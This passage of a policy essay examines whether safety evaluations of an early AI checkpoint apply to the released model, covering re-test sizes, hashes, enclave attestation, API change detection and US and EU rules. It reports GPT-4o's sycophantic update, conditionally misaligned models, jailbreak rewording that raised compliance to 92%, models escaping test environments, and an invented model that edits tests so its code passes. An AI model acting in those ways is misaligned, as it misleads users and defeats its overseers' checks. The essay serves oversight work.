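A single run can also make two versions look more alike than they are. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the error ranges of GPT-6 Astra's and GPT-6 Sol's first scores overlapped. Over three runs, Astra solved all 25 problems every time, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three. The researchers also found an apparent gap between versions that disappeared when they tested again.

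Testers would save time if they could predict which requests the new version would handle differently. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in updates to open models. Average accuracy rose with each update, but the new versions also failed some questions that the old ones had answered correctly. In five updates tested on one set of programming problems, there were between 17 and 40 such failures per update. No single sign, such as low confidence, predicted these failures across all tasks and updates. These updates were whole new releases, so a late checkpoint would probably differ less from the final model, but testers would have the same difficulty choosing which tests to repeat.

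### How many trials a re-test needs

Rare failures require large tests. Suppose version A fails on 1% of requests and version B on 2%. Testers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For two equal, independent samples, the number of trials per version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, n is about 2,300. The required n grows quickly as failures become rarer.

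| Failure rates to tell apart | Trials needed per version |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | About 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | About 235,000 |

A re-test of 100 requests has a 13% chance of finding no failures when the true failure rate is 2%. Even the smallest increase in the table would add 100 failures per million requests, which matters if the failures are severe.

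Giving both versions the same requests can reduce the number needed, because testers can look at the cases that changed. If 1% of requests went from safe to unsafe and none went the other way, about 800 shared requests would be enough. The reduction is smaller if changes in both directions partly cancel out. Latif and colleagues compared the largest Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off on 1,626 shared requests, and the difference of 1.7 points narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

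Testers can rarely run thousands of trials when each one requires an agent to work for hours or an expert to check every step of a laboratory plan. These tests may therefore give matching results for the early checkpoint and the released version only because they are too small to detect the change.

### What automated re-tests miss

An automated re-test can be large enough and still fail to measure the behaviour that matters. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It began withdrawing the update four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because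 of the favourable user results.

None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The experts who tested the model by hand gave a vague warning but did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had checked several of the changes one at a time, and each had looked beneficial. It later concluded that the changes, when combined, had probably weakened a training signal that kept flattery in check. Evidence that each late change is harmless by itself therefore does not establish that the released version is harmless.

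Standard questions can also miss behaviour that appears only in certain settings. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes several models trained on a mixture of insecure code and examples of helpful, harmless behaviour. The models appeared well behaved on standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding, more often when the mixture contained more insecure code. Repeating the same standard tests would have confirmed the earlier result without revealing the problem.

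Human testers can change their approach when a model refuses. Latif and colleagues imitated part of this by rewriting harmful requests in 20 styles. One small Qwen model complied with 13% of the original requests but with 92% of those rewritten in the most effective style. An expert may need days to find wording that defeats one version, and further training can stop that wording from working while making the model vulnerable to another. Replaying the expert's old messages tests only whether the old wording still works.

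OpenAI's approach has this weakness. It tests an earlier checkpoint in full, then confirms only the automated results on the final one. Boeing made a similar mistake when it re-checked the danger of a stronger MCAS in a simulator that left out the alarms a real crew would face.

### When early results can carry over

The case for applying an early result to the released model is strongest when the result reveals a danger. A developer that learns a checkpoint can help with an attack should assume that the released model can too, unless new tests show otherwise. If the assumption is wrong, the developer will usually have added an unnecessary safeguard or delayed the release.

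A finding that a dangerous ability is absent can reasonably apply to the released model if the score was far below the danger threshold and later training was brief and unrelated to that ability. The developer should also be able to say exactly what that training contained, and should repeat the test on the released model at its highest reasoning setting. If the score was close to the threshold, even a small gain could make the early result useless.

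A model's refusals and general conduct should be tested again after any further training. Testers can use the early findings to decide which weaknesses to look for, but experts should also have time to search the final version for new ones. If the developer has fixed a problem, only a test of the repaired version can show that the fix worked.

Test results carry over least reliably when customers can retrain the model themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites experiments that removed safety training with a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars' worth of computing. The developer's tests of the original release, however thorough, do not show that the altered copies are safe.

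Old results can also mislead when the product has not changed. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI models repeatedly improved small programs that checked whether an action was allowed. The programs passed every initial test, and then the researchers changed how permissions worked. In 22 of 48 runs, selecting programs by their old scores kept an unsafe one in use, even though a correct one was available. When the researchers updated the scores with new tests, the selected program passed the main test suite in all 48 runs, but separately designed tests still found unsafe behaviour in three of those runs.

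## How can a reviewer confirm that the released model is the one tested?

An outside reviewer usually cannot confirm today that the released model is the one tested, because AI companies do not publish the information needed to match a test report to the model they serve. The tools exist. A hash can show whether two files of weights are identical, secure hardware can show which file a computer is running, and statistical tests can show whether a public service's answers have changed. NRC inspectors could compare the finished reactors at Vogtle with their licence, but an AI tester normally sees only a model's name and its answers.

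### Why a name is not enough

Other companies' software reaches a model through an interface called an API, and each request names the model it is for. The name is often an alias, which the model's developer can switch to a new model at any time. DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) counted ten documented releases behind that name over nineteen months. Anthropic and Google also document aliases that move to newer versions.

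A dated name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 is more precise than an undated one, but it helps a reviewer only if the test report uses it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not specify which dated version produced them.

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, using 29 questions about what an outsider can find out, such as whether customers can choose a fixed version and whether the safety report identifies the version tested. The average score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. One researcher did all the scoring and a co-author then checked the evidence, which is less reliable than two people scoring independently.

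| What the company makes public | Companies (out of nine) |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety measurements in numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented way to fix on one unchanging version | 5 |
| A list of which version each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety report naming the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to match the served model to its safety report | 0 |

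Anthropic is the only company that names the version tested, and Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. However, some results for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is cautious, but that score may not come from the model that customers use.

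The researchers judged only what outsiders could verify, so the zero in the last row does not mean that companies release untested models. Most of them publish a good deal of safety testing. The gap is wider for chatbots, since none of the seven companies that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated version the chatbot uses.

### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so a match is very strong evidence that the files are identical. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights, either.

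The tester puts the hash of the tested weights in the report, and someone computes the hash of the released weights at launch to compare the two. Hashes would have shown how OpenAI fixed a problem with GPT-6.2 Astra, whose first version rarely refused to help evade DNA screening when its biology filters were off. If the updated version had the same hash, OpenAI must have used new instructions rather than more training.

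Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, already identifies each version by a hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other 15 companies they examined, six of which also host other developers' models. Replicate's customers still have to trust it to run the version that the hash identifies.

A matching hash also doesn't cover the system prompt, tools or filters. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes three occasions in 2025 when rogue employees or faulty updates changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The same year, bugs in Anthropic's serving systems degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. One bug stopped the model from choosing its most likely words, so it sometimes answered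 English questions with Thai or Chinese characters. None of these problems required a change to the weights, so a hash of the weights file could have matched throughout.

A developer can narrow this gap by also hashing the system prompt, the filters and the serving software. The list will then change more often, and many of the changes will be harmless.

### An example: one more week of training

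Suppose a tester receives a checkpoint on 1 June and records its hash, which begins 7c1e. The developer trains the model for another week and releases it on 10 June with a hash that begins b940. Because the hashes differ, the tester knows that the tester's report describes different weights from the released ones.

Comparing hashes shows whether the model file changed, but not by how much. On average, about half of the 256 bits differ between the hashes of two different files, whether the developer altered one weight or all of them. A mismatch can therefore result from a trivial change. Matching hashes also do not rule out an important change elsewhere in the product.

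| What the developer did after the test | Hash of the weights file | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Saved the same weights in a different file format | Differs | Same |
| Trained for one more week | Differs | Unknown until someone tests it |
| Rewrote the system prompt | Matches | May change |
| Turned off a content filter | Matches | More dangerous answers may get through |

To decide whether the early results still apply, the tester needs:

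- a record of the extra training, including its purpose, the examples and rewards used, and the number of steps
- access to both versions, to give them the same requests and count how often the outcomes differ
- new results for the abilities and refusals that mattered most in the first test
- the system prompt, filters, tools and compression used in the public product
- evidence that the public service is running the file whose hash begins b940

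The training record is hard to check from outside. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that attacking a model to find its weaknesses cannot show whether the developer followed an agreed training procedure, or whether the served model is the expected checkpoint. The paper proposes recording the fine-tuning process in a form others can audit. Without a record like this, the tester has to accept the developer's description of the extra week.

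### How secure hardware can show which model is running

The last item on the list is a job for a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an outsider can use this key to check what the enclave is running:

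1. The enclave hashes each layer of software as it loads.
2. The chip signs the list of hashes. This signed list is called an attestation.
3. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and makes sure that the list is new.
4. The outsider compares the hashes with those of the software that should be running, and sends data only if they match.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how this method can connect a safety test to a public service. The developer and the tester each load encrypted material into an enclave, which runs the test. The enclave signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes it in a public log. When the developer later offers the model to users, another enclave hashes the weights it receives and stops if their hash does not match the one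 in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the tested model.

This is the link that Abraham and Bucknall could not find at any company. However, the prototype was small, running a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights.

The design also allows a developer to test a compressed copy and release the full model, with an attestation that the copy came from the original. The attestation proves the copy's origin but not that the two models behave alike, so the developer still needs to argue that the test results carry over to the full model.

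Attestation requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack some enclaves. Attestation covers the filters and the system prompt only if the developer includes them in what the enclave measures. It also cannot show that the test was adequate.

### What comparing answers can detect

If a company does not use secure hardware, outsiders can compare the public service's answers with those of a reference, such as the tested checkpoint or the same service a month earlier. An exact text match is not a reliable test, because small rounding differences, which depend partly on what other requests the computer is handling, can change a word and then everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model given the same input 1,000 times produced 80 different outputs, even though it was set to always choose the likeliest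 next word.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test of whether a service is running the same model as a reference copy. The researchers collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both sources, then checked whether answers differed more between the sources than within each one. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as compression. They also tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not fit the weights Meta had published.

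The test is easy to weaken. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a compressed model with answers from the original. When a fifth of the answers came from the compressed model, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate.

A more sensitive method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and compares the average probabilities over time. On 290 slightly altered versions of small open models, it could detect as little as one step of fine-tuning. Given a changed and an unchanged model, it scored the changed one as more suspicious 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Gao and colleagues' test and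 50% for guessing. This result is the most relevant to a late checkpoint, which may differ from the released model by only a little training.

Checking a service every hour this way would cost about 14 cents a year. The researchers monitored 189 services over more than four months, most of them for only part of that time, and found 37 suspected changes. They could not tell whether the companies had changed the models or only the computers and software running them. Two companies replied that they could not share details, and two others did not reply. The method also works only if a service reveals its probabilities, and only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, did so.

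Chauvin and colleagues later found a way to detect changes to a model from its text output alone. They searched for inputs on which the model was almost evenly split between two next tokens, because even a tiny change to the weights can then change which one it picks. This cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, built a test on models' tendency to favour certain answers when asked to pick something at random, such as a number or a colour. They asked each service five such questions 50 times. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time about whether the service was using the named model. Each check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. But the test had to distinguish entirely different models, which is easier than detecting that the same model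 has had another week of training.

Their test also raised alarms when the model had stayed the same. It flagged GPT-6 Sol every time after larger changes to the system prompt, such as adding a persona or a long passage of neutral text. These alarms are useful for checking whether the product changed, but they are misleading as evidence that the weights changed.

A checker who has a copy of the weights can run a much stricter test. A service picks each word using a random seed, which is a starting number for its random choices. Karvonen and colleagues replayed answers with the same seed and found that over 98% of tokens matched when the model was unchanged. They could detect compression to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer would be stronger still, but current methods are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate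 that a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

A dishonest service could recognise test questions and send only those to the approved model. To counter this, *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the company publish a hash committing it to one model, and that its servers record about a kilobyte of data for each token they produce. Auditors pose as ordinary customers and reveal themselves only after receiving an answer, when they demand proof that that model produced it.

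### Secrecy, cost and contracts

Developers do not want valuable weights to leave their control. Testers want to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them might train on them, even by accident. In a trial that protected both the weights and the questions, Trask and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave, using unpublished questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests. AVERI, an institute that works on checking AI systems, handled the encrypted questions and judged the answers.

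The testers still had to trust Google in two ways. AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect, because running the model entirely on open-source code would have taken too much engineering. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. The trial covered only the test, so to show that the public receives the same model, Google would have to run its public service in attested hardware as well.

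Estimates of the cost vary mainly with the type of chip. Schnabl and colleagues paid $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in their enclave, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without one and $0.12 on a graphics chip, the usual hardware for AI. The slower processor therefore multiplied the cost by about 22, and the enclave roughly doubled that. Cai and colleagues used a graphics chip with a built-in enclave, which reduced the chip's output by less than 3% when it handled 64 requests at once and by about 15% when it handled one at a time.

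Those figures are for models that fit on one chip. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concluded that confidential testing must become much more efficient before it is practical for the most advanced models, which run on many chips together. In their later trial, Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Standard contracts and software could reduce that work in future tests.

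A plain hash avoids both objections because it takes very little computation and does not expose the weights. Publishing hashes would reveal whenever a company changes its model, which the company may want to keep from competitors. It could instead give the hashes to its testers in confidence.

A reviewer can compare answers without the developer's help, but contracts can restrict this. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broader bans on using the service to compete with them. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a ban on competing use, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. Companies reasonably want to stop rivals from copying their models, but the same wording could discourage an independent tester. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test in good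 faith for research, auditing or public oversight, if they publish their methods and notify the company.

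## Which changes should send an AI model back for review?

Further training, looser safeguards or powerful new tools should send an AI model back for at least some new tests, because each can invalidate earlier findings. State laws in the US don't require this, but they do make developers publish a report when they release a new or "substantially modified" model, and largely let them decide which changes are substantial. The European Union's voluntary code is stricter. A company that signs it must redo its risk assessment before releasing a change that seriously weakens its case for the model's safety.

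The main difficulty in writing a re-review trigger is defining which changes are important enough to count, and deciding who applies the definition.

### What current rules count as a change

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model powerful enough to pose large-scale risks. The report must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. The company therefore has to write down some of the assumptions behind its argument that an earlier review carries over to a changed model, before anyone knows whether those assumptions will hold.

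A company must update the report if it has reason to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". The code's examples include further post-training, access to more tools and a larger reasoning budget, so the requirement can apply even when the model's weights have not changed. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full new risk assessment before putting the changed model on the market. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions for models that have not changed.

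The company still judges whether a change is material, and it chooses when to run the lighter tests that the code requires during development. But the AI Office receives a document explaining the company's reasoning and can question it. The FAA's certification engineers had no such document for the MCAS redesign.

The Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act address a related question, which is when a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties. It generally does so only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This threshold is simple to apply but a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on only 6,000 coding examples, a tiny amount compared with its original training.

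California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. The law does not define "substantially modified", and each large developer explains in its own published safety framework how it decides whether a model qualifies.

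A developer can meet this duty without giving the changed model to an outside tester. The law also does not explicitly require assessments to use the final weights, so a report could summarise tests of an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI's report on o1 partly did. A developer that hid this might break the law's separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

California's trigger also comes too late to catch most of the drift between early review and release. If outsiders test a model in May and the developer retrains it in June, it still counts as a new model when it launches in July. The developer publishes one report at launch, and the retraining adds no further requirement.

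Developers can set their own thresholds high. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, since replaced, called for a comprehensive new assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. A few weeks of extra training would normally have fallen well below both thresholds.

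New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including the "substantially modified" trigger. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the two laws with Illinois's SB 315, which shares their main subjects of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois also requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audit takes place even if the developer thinks nothing important has changed, but an auditor who disagreed might do so up to a year after customers began using the new version.

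| Rule | What triggers it | What the developer must do | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | A change that "materially undermined" the safety justification | Reassess the risks and update its report, before release if the change is deliberate | Whether the change is material |
| California SB 53 | Deployment of a new or "substantially modified" model | Publish a report | Which modifications are substantial |
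| New York RAISE Act | The same as California | Publish a report | Which modifications are substantial |
| Illinois SB 315 | The passing of a year, for the audit | Obtain an independent audit | Much of the safety framework it must follow |

How California interprets its undefined phrase could matter elsewhere. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that lawmakers are drawing on the state laws for a possible federal bill.

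### Three proposals in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating advanced models, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The proposals differ in what evaluators would examine, which affects what happens when a model changes.

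Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a catastrophic-risk assessment necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers would have to publish information before or when they deployed a new or substantially modified model, much as in California.

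The definition is circular, because a developer must decide that a change calls for a risk assessment before the change counts as substantial. It also fits changes around the model better than changes to its weights. A developer that retrained a released model and offered it with the same features under the same name could argue that it had not changed how it deployed the model. But the bill's definition of a frontier model lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with any "other substantial modification", which implies that retraining counts. The regulator would have had to settle the matter in the detailed criteria that the bill required it to write within 180 days.

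OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives nearly the same examples of deployment changes that call for a new assessment. It also covers updates that make a model unexpectedly more capable. The July bill's definition did not cover such updates, although a jump in ability is an obvious reason to retest a model.

The bill's outside reviews would not have been tied to one version of a model either. Licensed organisations would have assessed the safety framework, governance and risk monitoring of any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A company could pass the review and then replace its models several times under the same framework. This is reasonable if the framework reliably catches dangerous changes, but Boeing and the FAA missed a dangerous change to the 737 MAX even though they followed the established certification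 process.

Under the bill, giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation did not count as deploying it, so developers could have shared a checkpoint for early testing without having to publish a report. The government could also have intervened after a model changed. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes emergency orders that could suspend or restrict models, even inside the company that made them. Such an order could address danger in whichever version existed at the time, but only after somebody had noticed it.

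Trahan published a summary of an updated bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it would set no binding federal safety standards. It would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on several of the same subjects.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closer to aircraft certification, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the checking. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the bill on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues do not describe a rule for models that change after approval. If an approval covers one exact set of weights, a company that retrains its model every few weeks would almost always have an application pending, but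 if it covers a named model, the company could replace the weights behind that name without seeking approval again.

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. The administration has not published its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders cannot check how it treats later changes. Conner adds that it is unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which could affect testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

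The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican behind any of the three proposals. The sponsors released an outline in November and were still asking experts for comments, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

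The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep to them. Such a limit could trigger a new review, because a sudden rise in a model's capabilities would exceed the limit whether the cause was more training, a better tool or something nobody had identified. It would not catch a model that became less cautious without becoming more capable.

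Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people. That liability would give them a reason to examine late changes even where no rule requires it, since good results from an earlier checkpoint would help them little if the released version caused the harm.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. Anthropic released three models in its Fable series between June and November 2026, about one every two and a half months. At that pace, it would release seven more before those measures took effect.

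### Four ways to handle two more weeks of training

The choice of rule affects both delay and risk, as an invented case shows. Outside testers spend 20 working days on a checkpoint of a model. It solves 20 of their 100 hacking tasks, and they think it would need stronger safeguards if it solved 40. It also refuses almost all harmful requests.

After the testers finish, the company trains the model for two more weeks on programming problems. Its score on an ordinary coding test rises from 70% to 78%. The extra skill also helps with hacking, so the model can now solve 29 of the 100 tasks. And when a program it has written fails a test, the model now sometimes edits the test so that the program passes. Nobody outside the company knows about either change.

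The table counts the delay from the end of the two weeks, when the company would otherwise release the model.

| Approach | Delay | New evidence | Main risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model and test the final version | 28 days, and longer if the company has to fix something | Four weeks of expert tests on the released weights | Harm inside the company while testing continues |
| Test early and repeat key tests | 7 days | New hacking and refusal scores, plus a few days of expert probing | The new habit, if nobody looks for it |
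| Agree permitted changes in advance | 1 day | The company's own scores, checked against agreed limits | A badly chosen limit, or a change that no limit covers |
| Place evaluators inside the company | 2 days | Test scores from during the training, and the training records | Evaluators who overlook the problem or cannot stop the release |

### Freezing the model

If testers examine the same weights that customers will receive, nobody has to argue that results from an earlier version still apply, and comparing two hashes can confirm that the files match. Testing the final weights is most worthwhile when a release would be hard to reverse, such as when a developer publishes the weights for anyone to copy. In the invented case, four more weeks would give the testers a good chance of finding both the editing habit and the higher hacking score.

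The company could avoid the delay by releasing the checkpoint the testers had already studied and saving the coding improvement for its next model. That would be the easiest safe choice, although a company that expects a rival to launch first may not accept it.

Fixing a problem changes the model, so a strict freeze would require another full round of tests after each fix. If one round in four finds something the company must fix, the average number of rounds is 1 / (1 − 0.25), or 1.33, and the average delay grows from 28 days to about 37, excluding the time needed to make the fixes. OpenAI's repair of GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals would have triggered a new round only 11 days before the model's release. A strict rule could therefore discourage companies from fixing small problems that testers find late.

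The testers also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal to require CAISI evaluations before release but let developers go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Under this rule, the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. Removing the deadline would solve this problem, but an understaffed agency could then hold up safe models indefinitely.

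A freeze before public release does not address the dangers METR described inside the company. A developer can later stop its employees from using a model, but the risk of theft remains for as long as the weights exist. Jacobs said when announcing the SAFE AI Act outline that companies' models had already broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. METR still considers testing before release necessary, so its argument supports adding early tests while keeping the final ones.

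### Repeating the key tests

A company that tests early and repeats part of the work later gets most of the benefit of a long study without a long delay. This works best when testers can repeat the important measurements automatically and the first results were far from any danger level.

In the example, the model scores 29% on the repeated hacking test. With only 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the true figure could be from 20% to 38%. The model is probably still below the danger level of 40%, but most of the original safety margin may be gone. The nine extra successes could also be due to chance. Comparing the two versions task by task would show whether the new successes were on the hardest tasks, which would be more worrying.

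People usually choose which evaluations to repeat based on what the first round found. In this case, the first evaluators had no reason to measure whether the model edited tests, because it did not do so then. An expert with a few days might notice the habit, especially if the company explained that the extra training had rewarded the model for passing tests. Repeating only the old automated questions would miss it.

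The repeat therefore needs new tests aimed at whatever the extra training rewarded, and time for experts to explore the model without a script. Whether to run a longer study should depend on the results. A score whose margin of error reached the danger level would justify stopping the release, but a score of 21% with no new behaviour would not.

### Agreeing permitted changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical devices that use AI. Makers can improve these devices by training them on more patients' data, but they normally have to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make the planned changes without a new application.

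The FDA's final guidance, issued in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. First, the maker describes each intended change in enough detail for the FDA to assess it. Second, the maker sets out a protocol covering what data it will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass and how it will deliver that version to users. If a new version fails a test, the maker cannot release it under the plan. Third, the maker assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. The FAA's rules handled the combined effect of changes badly for the 737 MAX.

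The FDA has described an imaginary intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. A plan could let the maker retrain it to give fewer false alarms, as long as it detected real emergencies at least as well as before. If the retrained monitor could also predict an emergency 15 minutes ahead, the maker would need a new application to sell it for that purpose, because the plan did not cover the new use.

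Congress also guarded against gradual drift. Makers often get clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the FDA must compare the new device with the version of the older one that it originally reviewed, so changes made under the plan don't become part of the baseline for later devices.

A plan for the invented model might allow up to three weeks of extra coding training and require the hacking score to stay below 30%. The company could run the test overnight, find that the model scored 29% and release it the next day. The regulator would have done most of its work before the training began, when a refusal would cost the company less.

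That limit would be badly designed because it doesn't account for the margin of error. If the plan required the top of the margin to stay below 30%, the model could solve at most 21 of the 100 tasks, only one more than the original checkpoint, so the limit would block almost any improvement. With 1,000 tasks, the margin would shrink and the model could score up to about 27%. The finished model would fail either version of the stricter rule and go back to the testers. Plans of this kind therefore need large tests, or safety margins wide enough to make up for a small test.

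A general-purpose model is also harder to plan for than a medical monitor. The monitor has a defined use, and hospital records can show whether its alarms were right. A chatbot can help with thousands of tasks, and training for one can change how it behaves in others. The invented plan permitted coding practice and set a limit on hacking, but nobody thought to set one on editing tests. Listing the permitted training does not solve this, because the same examples can have different effects depending on what the model learns from them.

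Advance plans are better suited to narrow changes whose effects people can measure well, such as compressing the weights or adjusting a content filter. A plan could let a developer compress a model if the original and compressed versions, given the same requests, produced different outcomes on less than a set percentage of them, and if none of the differences involved weapons. It could also require the model to go back to the testers whenever training used new rewards, so that no one would have to judge whether the change was substantial.

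### Putting evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside the leading AI companies, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that the law should require them.

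Evaluators who stay throughout development do not have to wait for the company to report a change. In the example, they could test the model after one week of extra training and again at the end. A rise in the hacking score from 20% to 25% and then 29% would be easier to interpret than a single new score, and they would see the first increase before training finished. They could also read the training records and might find that the model was earning rewards on programs whose tests it had edited. The company might then remove the faulty reward before the behavior became established.

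The access can also create a false sense of security. A large company may run many experiments at once, and evaluators could miss the important one. They may come to depend on employees to tell them where to look, as the FAA's training officials depended on Boeing's technical pilots. They may also become reluctant to delay the work of colleagues they see every day. The 737 MAX is only a partial guide, because the authorised engineers inside Boeing were its own employees. The SAFE AI Act would use government staff, who could report a problem without going through a company manager.

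Evaluators also need authority, because if they can only record the higher hacking score, the company could still release the model on schedule. Amodei's proposal and the SAFE AI Act both give the government power to intervene, but somebody would still have to decide what result justified using it. Without a limit set in advance, the evaluators would have to argue for a delay just when the company was most eager to launch.

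Amodei also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A four-week study would fit within that period, but the wait would probably not apply here, because an eight-point gain in coding would probably not make a model "much stronger". The wait suits large jumps between generations better than late changes within one.

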